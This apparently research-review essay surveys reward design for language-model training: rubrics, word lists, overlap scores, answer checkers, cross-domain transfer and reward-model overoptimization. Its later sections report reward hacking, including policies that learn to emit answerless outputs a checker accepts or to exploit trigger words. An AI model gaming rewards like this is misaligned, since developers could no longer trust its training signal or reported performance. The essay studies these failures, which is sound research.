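In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays with a 16-criterion, 100-point rubric. Essays by language models averaged 71.8 and those by school students 53.4. Spelling and an appropriately formal style accounted for 45% of the gap. School students did best on natural phrasing and creative content, but the readers agreed very little on these criteria. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement between individual readers was 0.61 for the total score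 and at most 0.19 for natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria.

Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, so under GRPO a policy of that standard would get no useful signal from the spelling rule. More of the signal would have to come from criteria on which the readers disagreed, such as creativity. The evidence is limited, because there were only six student essays and the readers also guessed each essay's authorship while scoring it. But people did the scoring, so a better grader would not have solved the problem.

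Another objection is that separate scores miss how the parts of a piece of writing depend on each other. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that in a story a character's psychology shapes the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone expresses the theme. *QUIET* (2026) makes the same argument about weighted sums, but accepts that rubrics suit standardised tasks. The objection holds against the simplest rubric rewards, as in the bicarbonate example, where good arithmetic makes up for a dangerous dose. It is weaker against the class probabilities that Mu and colleagues multiply together, or against a grader that reads the whole rubric and gives one score. But nobody can see which rule produced a single overall score, so it loses some of the explicitness that was the reason for writing rules.

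The most direct test comes from law, where lawyers judged the same work with and without a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following different instructions for each level. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 scores using rubrics that legal experts had written for the tasks, and made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers.

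The choices matched the intended order of quality closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, which also took more than twice as long to produce. Model graders showed the same pattern, so the rubrics or the practice of scoring answers one at a time caused at least part of the problem.

The gap is much narrower for single judgments, since combining many choices cancels out much of the error in each. The better answer won 66.9% of individual comparisons when the model chose directly and 54.2% when it used rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%. The result also depends on how Yang and colleagues created the three levels. If their instructions changed qualities that the rubrics didn't cover, the rubric scores were unlikely to reflect the difference. That omission would still be a serious weakness for a developer who wants to use rubrics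 as rewards, because training can improve only what the score measures.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a more extreme failure. A grader received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish exam in public procurement law. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. But the review also cites a study of US law exams in which a grader that compared pairs of answers using the rubric did no better than one that scored each answer against it. Comparison is therefore not always better, and model graders that compare answers have their own faults, such as favouring the longer one.

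One reply from supporters of written rules is to change the rules as the policy improves. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, note that a criterion stops being informative once every output meets it, and they revised rubrics during training to target the remaining flaws. On three types of video task, this scored 3.82 points higher on average than keeping the rubrics fixed. Revising rubrics helps with criteria like the spelling rule, but someone or something still has to notice and describe the flaws that are left.

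Chen and colleagues describe a related method that counts an output's errors instead of its merits. They reason that a task with many good answers may still have a limited number of typical mistakes. This method would suit the Polish judgments, where a few fundamental errors should have outweighed everything else. It is less useful for telling a competent essay from an excellent one, since both may be free of obvious mistakes.

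OpenAI proposes using written rules to enforce specific requirements, such as avoiding slang in an essay, and a reward model trained on human preferences to judge qualities such as overall coherence. The total reward already includes a term for each. Mu and colleagues tested this combination only on safety and left essays to future work. Wang and Xiong's results suggest that it can also help in general conversation.

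## Why rules lose their meaning in another domain

A fixed rule that works in one domain can fail in another in three ways. It may misjudge the outputs it scores (a loss of *accuracy*), or it may be unable to score many of the new tasks at all (a loss of *coverage*). The *skill* a policy gained by training on the rule in the old domain may also not help in the new one.

These failures can occur separately. A checker for school mathematics doesn't cover requests for a poem, because a poem has no reference answer, but mathematics training might still make a model better at writing poems. A word list can score any text, so its coverage is complete, but its scores may mean very little outside its own domain.

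### The argument from conventions

The argument that rules transfer poorly has three premises:

1. A fixed rule scores a surface feature of a text, such as the words in it.
2. The feature goes with quality only because of a domain's conventions.
3. Conventions differ between domains.

The strict GSM8K checker, for example, looks for four hash signs because the dataset's answers use them. It would find nothing in a physics textbook, even a good one.

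Word lists and overlap scores fit this description well, but a checker that runs code does not. Suppose the task is again to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. One program compares the numbers, and another sorts them and returns the last. The two share hardly any text, but both return 5 for the input (5, 1), so both pass. This kind of check works the same way for a sorting routine and a payroll system, except for the tests, which someone has to write for each task anyway.

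Answer checkers for mathematics fall in between. In any domain, 1/2 equals 0.5, but a checker first has to find the answer and read its notation, and both steps depend on convention. Xin measured how often these steps fail by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default settings, and 93% of its failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the expression. These faults are easy to repair, and without them Math-Verify would have accepted nearly 99%.

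A feature needs a convention to connect it to quality only when it stands in for something it doesn't measure, as when a count of negative words is used as a sign of bad news. A keyword count that checks a user's explicit request doesn't need one.

The third premise holds to varying degrees, since conventions may differ little between neighbouring domains and a great deal between distant ones. The recall of answer checkers falls from mathematics to general science, which suggests a large difference between those two. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison of how well different rewards separate right answers from wrong ones on general questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule scored 0.61 and a model-based checker only 0.69. A reward that uses no checker, only the average probability that the policy assigns to the words of the reference answer, scored about 0.90.

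Replacing a rule with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because learned reward models also lose accuracy in new domains, as they did in the move from chat to mathematics and code. The argument from conventions gives a reason to expect rules to transfer poorly, but it doesn't show that the alternatives do better.

### Negative words in company filings

Finance offers a well-documented example of a rule losing accuracy in a new domain. Many researchers measured how pessimistic a company's report was by counting words from the negative list of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general word list from psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the negative list on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the "negative" word count came from words that are not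 usually negative in finance.

By this list, the sentence "The board approved capital for a foreign mine" contains four negative words: "board", "capital", "foreign" and "mine". "The company restated its results after a felony investigation" is much worse news for shareholders, but "restated", "felony" and "investigation" are not on the list. In the actual filings, seven words, including "tax", "costs" and "capital", made up more than a quarter of the negative count. "Liability" and "vice" were also common, though "vice" in a filing is usually part of the title "vice-president".

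Words like "tax" and "costs" appear in nearly every filing, so they mostly add noise. "Mine" and "cancer" do more harm because they cluster in particular industries. "Mine" was the most common negative word in the reports of coal and precious-metals companies, and made up more than 25% of the negative count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" was the tenth most common negative word in the reports of drug companies. A researcher could therefore link pessimistic language to a financial outcome that is merely typical of mining companies. If a developer used the same count to reward optimistic writing, the policy would learn to avoid mentioning mines.

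Loughran and McDonald then tested the Harvard list against share prices. If the list captured bad news, companies whose reports contained more of its words should have had lower returns, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. They divided the reports into five groups by their share of negative words. With the Harvard list, returns showed no consistent pattern across the groups. With their own finance list, the typical return fell steadily as the share of negative words rose.

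The finance list supports the case for rules, because counting words still worked in finance once the list had changed. But someone had to study the new domain's vocabulary to change it. Researchers built the list by examining every word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings and considering how companies normally use it. The result had 2,337 negative words, about half of which were also on the Harvard list. They wanted a long list because managers who knew of a short one could avoid its words.

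A cheaper repair keeps the general list and changes how much each word counts:

weight = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] × log(N / df)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in a filing, *a* is the average word count in that filing, *N* is the number of filings and *df* is the number of filings that contain the word. For a word in 90% of filings, the last factor is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. For a word in only ten filings, it is log(50,115/10), or about 8.5. The division by (1 + log *a*) is the same for every word in a filing, so we can leave it out when comparing two words in the same filing. Before that division, a common word that occurs 100 times gets 5.6 × 0.1, or about 0.6, and a rare word that occurs once gets 8.5.

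This removed most of the influence of words like "tax" and largely closed the gap between the two lists. The table gives the t-statistic for each list's relation to returns. A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Word list | Simple share of words | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard list | −1.35 | −3.16 |
| Finance list | −2.64 | −3.11 |

Weighting helps less with "mine", since a word that occurs in only a few industries can keep a high weight, so Loughran and McDonald still recommended their own finance list. Among 585 filings by companies that faced lawsuits over alleged accounting fraud, only the finance list had a statistically significant relation to these cases, even with weighting. Together with company size and other factors, each list accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in share returns.

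One difference between newspaper stories and company filings is harder to fix with a better word list. Earlier research had found that companies with more negative newspaper coverage went on to report worse earnings relative to analysts' forecasts. In the filings, more negative words went with better earnings relative to forecasts, whichever list was used. Loughran and McDonald suggest that managers may write negatively to lower expectations. A journalist and a manager can use the same word in the same sense but for different reasons, so the same word count can predict opposite results in different kinds of documents.

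These are results about measurement, and nobody trained a model on either list.

### Overlap scores in technical chat

Overlap scores should be less vulnerable than word lists, because the reference text comes from the new domain and contains its vocabulary. Liu, Lowe and colleagues tested this in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), using casual conversations from Twitter and technical ones in which users of the Ubuntu operating system helped each other solve problems. They took 20 conversations from each source and gathered five possible replies to each conversation. One was a random reply from another conversation, one was written by a person for the study, and three came from chatbots. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how well each reply fitted the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

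The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the human ratings. BLEU-4 is the usual version of BLEU, and BLEU-2 compares only single words and pairs of words.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies from each source, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. BLEU's correlation was above that level on Twitter, but no score reached it on Ubuntu. The raters agreed with each other equally well on both sources, so people did not find the technical replies harder to judge.

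Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. A correct Ubuntu reply contains particular technical words that the chatbots were unlikely to produce, and good replies to a technical question may also vary more. Even on Twitter, replies much longer or shorter than the reference averaged 0.10 on a single-word version of BLEU, compared with 0.17 for replies closer in length, although people rated the two groups about equally.

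Matching exact words can't be the whole problem. Liu and colleagues also tested scores that represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings count as similar. These scores correlated at about 0.2 with human ratings on Twitter and did no better than chance on Ubuntu. All the scores may have done poorly because they compared each reply with a single reference.

The study is small and doesn't show that overlap scores fail in all conversation. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a system is given the content and only has to put it into words. They advised against using a score on a new task until someone has compared it with human judgments there. That is sensible, but the comparison requires some of the human effort that automatic scores were meant to save.

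### Questions that a rule cannot check

A rule can also be accurate but apply to only part of a domain. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of the exam questions in a large collection of Chinese school mathematics had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share fell to 45.4% in a college-level collection covering at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and civil engineering.

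Popular mathematics datasets make rules look more widely applicable than they are, because their answers are unusually short. The average reference answer is one word long in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH. In the test questions that Su and colleagues used, the average ranged from 34 words for elementary school to 54 for high school, often because answers included an explanation or had several parts.

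The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different rewards. The first was a rule that gave a reward if the reference answer appeared word for word anywhere in the output. The second came from a 7-billion-parameter checker model, which received the question, the reference answer and the end of the output. Before training, the model scored 43.4% on the mathematics test and 15.0% on the multi-subject test.

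| Training examples | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, checker | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

When Su and colleagues trained with the rule, multi-subject accuracy fell every time they added data, until almost none of the initial gain was left, whereas it kept rising with the checker. Mathematics training with the rule went well up to 60,000 examples, but it had also lost much of its gain by 100,000.

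The decline suggests that, besides having low coverage, the rule was rewarding bad outputs or rejecting good ones in a way that did more damage as training went on. Low coverage alone doesn't explain a decline, because if the rule had rejected every output on half the questions, the policy would have learned nothing from those questions but could still have learned from the rest.

This rule was very crude because it only checked whether the output contained the reference answer. If the reference was 3, an output that concluded with 13 got the reward. If the reference was a 40-word explanation, a correct answer in different words got nothing. A version with partial credit did even worse. It divided the number of words shared by the output and the reference by the number of distinct words across both, so a correct four-word answer that included a one-word reference earned only 0.25. A carefully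 written rule would probably have done better in mathematics, but it is hard to see what rule could recognise a correct explanation in law.

The test also favoured the checker. Su and colleagues trained it on 160,000 judgments by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used the same model to grade the final results. The policy might therefore have learned to satisfy that model's particular standards. This is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap, because the larger model's judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Agreement was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the other subjects, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

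Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested rules more fairly in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They used Math-Verify and stayed within mathematics and physics, but changed the form of the answer. They had a language model write 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written in many equivalent ways. In one of their examples, rule-based software rejected −4*in* because the reference was −4*n*i, with the letters in a different order and the i upright. In another, it rejected a correct formula that used *m* as its counting variable, where the reference used *n*.

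The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these problems and, for comparison, on competition mathematics with mostly short numerical answers. The table shows the model's average score over eight tests, which was 13.31 before training.

| Training problems | Math-Verify | Small trained checker | Large general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 28.67 | 29.93 | 30.45 |
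| Mathematical objects | 16.30 | 9.54 | 31.80 |

On competition problems, the choice of checker made little difference. On mathematical objects, training with the large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the checker raised the average by 18 points, while training with Math-Verify raised it by only 3. Moving from numbers to matrices can therefore be a change of domain for a checker, even though the subject is still mathematics.

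GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage because it had also written the problems and supplied the reference answers by majority vote. But the gap also appears on tests whose answers are easy to check. On AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, the policy trained with Math-Verify fell from 12.5% to 5.5%, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B rose to 22.7%.

Using a model to check answers does not guarantee that training will improve the policy. The small checker had 1.5 billion parameters and was specially trained to compare answers, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than it started. On 168 disputed answers, the checker agreed with human judges 82.7% of the time, and Math-Verify agreed only 5.95% of the time. Math-Verify's figure is misleading on its own because Aggarwal and colleagues chose only cases where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. One of the two therefore had to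 be wrong every time, and o3 was right in the other 94.05% of cases.

Developers can also extend a rule's coverage by rewriting the questions. The college questions that Su and colleagues used were originally multiple-choice, so a rule could have checked the chosen letter with few errors, but they removed the options to get free-form answers. Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much rewriting questions for rule-based checking harms training by generating new problems on the same topics with numerical or multiple-choice answers. Training on the numerical problems gave an average score of 31.19, close to the 31.80 from training on problems with mathematical objects as answers. Training on multiple-choice problems gave 25.15 and was the worst of the three even on multiple-choice tests.

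Multiple-choice options change the task because a model can work backwards from them. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 57.2%. If a problem has a suitable numerical answer, asking for that number therefore seems to make it checkable with little change to the task. Adding options makes checking easier but gives the model less practice at finding an answer for itself.

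### What a model learns for other domains

Poor coverage would matter less if training on checkable questions also improved a model at everything else. Training on instruction checks helped only partly with the new checks in IFBench, and the results for whole domains are mixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares models trained in four domains with checkable answers. For each model, it calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy in the other three domains. In nine of the twelve pairings, this minimum was higher than before training.

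Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on, improving results in all three others, with a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning. SQL, the language of database queries, was the most isolated. Models trained on other domains had guarantees below 13% on SQL, and training on SQL lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4.0 points. For mathematics, however, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought only limited gains in other domains, although it preserved a model's other abilities better than imitating solutions did.

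The effect of training on other domains also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell.

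Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in the strategies a model uses. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training. In samples of equal size, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy based on binary search in all 16 answers.

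In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that work on the most similar training problems and drops the others. It leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining strategies unchanged. If *S* is the set of strategies that training keeps and *M* is the set that works on a new problem, then

P(working strategy after training) = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

where P₀ stands for probabilities before training. Suppose a model uses algebra with probability 0.5, lists every case with probability 0.3, and looks for a pattern in small examples with probability 0.2. Mathematics training keeps algebra and listing. On a new task where only listing works, the chance of a working strategy rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. On a task where only looking for patterns works, it falls from 0.2 to 0.

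The same reward can therefore help with one task and harm another, and two models with different habits can respond to it differently. Actual training does not follow the formula exactly. In the experiment, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Cheng and colleagues also found that adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but not every other skill.

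These comparisons do not show how much of the effect comes from the reward and how much from the questions. Developers usually change both at once, using answer checkers for mathematics and learned reward models for chat. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, questions from many subjects, or chat requests, using the same training method each time. The learned reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored responses without a reference answer.

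| Questions | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Learned reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Model-based checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Learned reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Learned reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

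MATH500 consists of 500 MATH problems, the AIME column averages three years of the contest, and the AlpacaEval column gives length-corrected win rates. Chat training with the reward model scored 79.2 on MATH500, nearly matching the 79.8 from mathematics training with checked answers, although only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics. Two runs with identical settings differed by 2 points on this test, so the 0.6-point difference is too small to be meaningful. In open conversation, chat training scored much higher, with 61.2 against 29.9 for mathematics training.

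Most of that lead came from changing the training questions. Replacing the answer checker with the reward model on the same mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then replacing those problems with chat requests added another 26.9. A developer who has only an answer checker can't train on those chat requests. For example, one asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, which has no reference answer. The checker's limited coverage therefore also limits the skills a model can practise.

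Training with a model-based checker on questions from many subjects raised the AlpacaEval score only to 35.1. General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size trained with the same checker on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3, so more checkable questions did not make up for the lack of open-ended ones.

The near tie in mathematics doesn't show that chat training teaches as much mathematics as answer checking. Random rewards greatly improved an earlier Qwen model on similar problems, so an 8-point gain on a Qwen model may reflect abilities it already had. Training on about 1,000 chat requests was enough to raise MATH500 to 76.4. Yin and colleagues found, however, that the gains came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting. They also repeated four runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where MATH500 rose only from 43.6 to 46.8 with answer checking and to 47.2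 with chat training.

The Llama results support the other half of the finding more strongly. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 after training on answer-checked mathematics, and to 35.1 after chat training. Llama already followed instructions before the experiment. The untrained Qwen model did not do so reliably, and on another conversation test about a quarter of its answers ran until they hit the length limit. Part of Qwen's large gain in conversation from mathematics training probably came from learning to finish an answer.

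All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only single replies. A language model judged the conversations, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, the win rates were much lower, but chat training still led training on answer-checked mathematics by 21.9 to 8.9. Chat training also led on another conversation test, by 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting.

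Answer checking still did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3 on AIME against 11.7 for chat training. Yin and colleagues got their best mathematics results, 83.2 on MATH500 and 14.7 on AIME, by training first on mathematics with answer checking and then on chat with the reward model. The resulting model scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.9 for answer checking alone and 61.2 for chat training alone.

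## Which rewards hold up when a model is trained against them

A score can stop working even within a single domain if writers adapt to it. Loughran and McDonald expected company managers to adapt, so they made their 2011 list of negative finance words long. The list became a leading one for software that analyzes company reports.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, studied whether companies responded to machine readers in 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016. They used the US regulator's log of every report download, and counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. They used downloads of a company's earlier reports to estimate how many machine readers it could expect for the next one.

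The researchers compared companies with many and few expected machine readers, before and after 2011. They also counted words on the older Harvard list, which had been available throughout. The two groups of companies had followed the same trend until 2011. After that, a one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads went with about 0.1 fewer finance-list words per 100, or roughly 5% of the usual number. "Restatement", "misstatement" and "alleged" were among the words that declined most. Harvard-list words showed no such drop.

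The study can't show what managers intended, and 2011 is an imperfect dividing line because a draft of the finance list had been public since 2009. The effect is also small. But a company files only a few reports a year and may never learn how a program scored them, while a policy in training gets a score for every output.

### How a rare error becomes common

Testing a reward on a fixed set of outputs measures how often it is wrong about them. In training, the reward also affects which outputs the policy generates next.

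Suppose a checker scores 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs correctly, and the exception is a kind of wrong answer that it always accepts. A test on a thousand outputs would probably miss the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million scored outputs, so at that rate about 530 would contain the error. Training would also make the error more common by rewarding it, most strongly on questions that the policy can't solve, where the faulty output may be the only one in its group to get a reward.

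As such outputs become more common, the checker becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The unreadable summaries that scored well on ROUGE are an early example. Goodhart's law, from economics, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Learned reward models and the falling true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

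The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* outputs and the proxy picks one. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, measures how far the outputs have moved. α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it disappears. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score rises from 0.75 at *d* = 1 to a peak of 1 at *d* = 2, then falls to 0.75 at *d* = 3 and 0 at *d* = 4, where the outputs are no better than the original policy's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

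Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Choosing outputs with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score on average, but by half as much as the proxy score.

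Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy lengthens its answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it may make the proxies look better than they are. All the reward models in the study had the same basic design, so a proxy may agree with the gold model more than it would with a person.

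Collecting more comparisons postpones the problem, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy any further, and additional optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. That is 500 times the data for about 40% more improvement.

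Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With error-free labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments only selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed policy had generated.

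The theory also assumes that developers collect every comparison in advance. They can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in *k* rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same.

### A second look at rejected answers

When answer checkers for mathematics make errors, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers on four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with the judgments of two human annotators. All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Recall, the share of correct answers accepted, averaged 86% for the weakest checker, which mostly compares strings, and 92% and 93% for the other two. Math-Verify, one of those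 two, had a recall of only 47% on general science questions.

A fixed rule rejected the answer 45° because the reference gave the same angle in radians, as π/4. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which can solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare.

Nearly every accepted answer is correct, so only the rejected ones need rechecking. Huang and colleagues sent those to a small language model and used the combined verdict to train Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the best result from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics tests after training on two datasets, and the third is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

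| Checker | Mathematics, DeepscaleR data | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 data | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With a general 1.5B model | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| With the same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| With general-verifier, another fine-tuned model | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding the general model raised the mathematics average by 2.3 points and increased training time by about 26%. Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the model by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. Its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

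This more accurate checker was a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to write outputs that contained no answer, and the checker accepted them. On the science questions, the two scores diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's best result was slightly below its score before training. The table shows only the best point in each run, so the 55.6 for mathematics does not reflect the later collapse.

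Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues reported no reward hacking with general-verifier, and it beat Math-Verify alone in all three columns. (The science questions came from the same team as general-verifier, which may have helped it there.)

Huang and colleagues also had a good result with xVerify, a fine-tuned checker that gives its verdict directly, while the other model-based checkers in the study write out their reasoning first. With xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended at its peak of 21.7%. They suggest that misleading text in an output can steer a checker's written reasoning, and that this is less likely when the checker gives a direct verdict. That is plausible, but only one training run supports it.

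Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers on wrong outputs designed to fool them. Across six representative kinds, the larger version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1%. General-verifier accepted up to 28.5% and the general 1.5B model up to 25.5%, although neither had caused visible problems in training. For the general 1.5B model, they suspect that the policy was too weak to find outputs that would fool it. A checker that works in training with a 7-billion-parameter policy may therefore fail with a stronger one.

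### Random errors and learnable errors

Counting errors is not enough to tell how a checker will affect training. Gupta and Joshi start from a measure that combines both error rates:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. They cite these rates for two checkers on 500 MATH problems:

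| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average reward, correct answer | Average reward, wrong answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If errors are random and J is above zero, most of the updates that go the wrong way cancel out over many outputs, and the policy learns at a speed roughly proportional to J. The language model in the table would give about 56% as strong a signal as the fixed rule. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

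Training can work even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so this result may understate the harm from errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

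J is much less useful when the policy can learn what triggers an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. Training with a perfect checker raised their models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
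|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower start, then a rise |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any output that contains a chosen word | Stops improving too early, or collapses |

A policy can learn to avoid a false negative, but it still has to solve the problem to get the reward. When the checker rejected English, for example, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False negatives do more harm when they cover a whole type of question, because the policy gets no signal about that type.

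If a policy can learn what triggers a false positive, it can earn the reward without solving the problem. The last error in the table works like a word-list score with only one word, placed inside an answer checker. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with this error and one choice of word, and 0.6% with another word.

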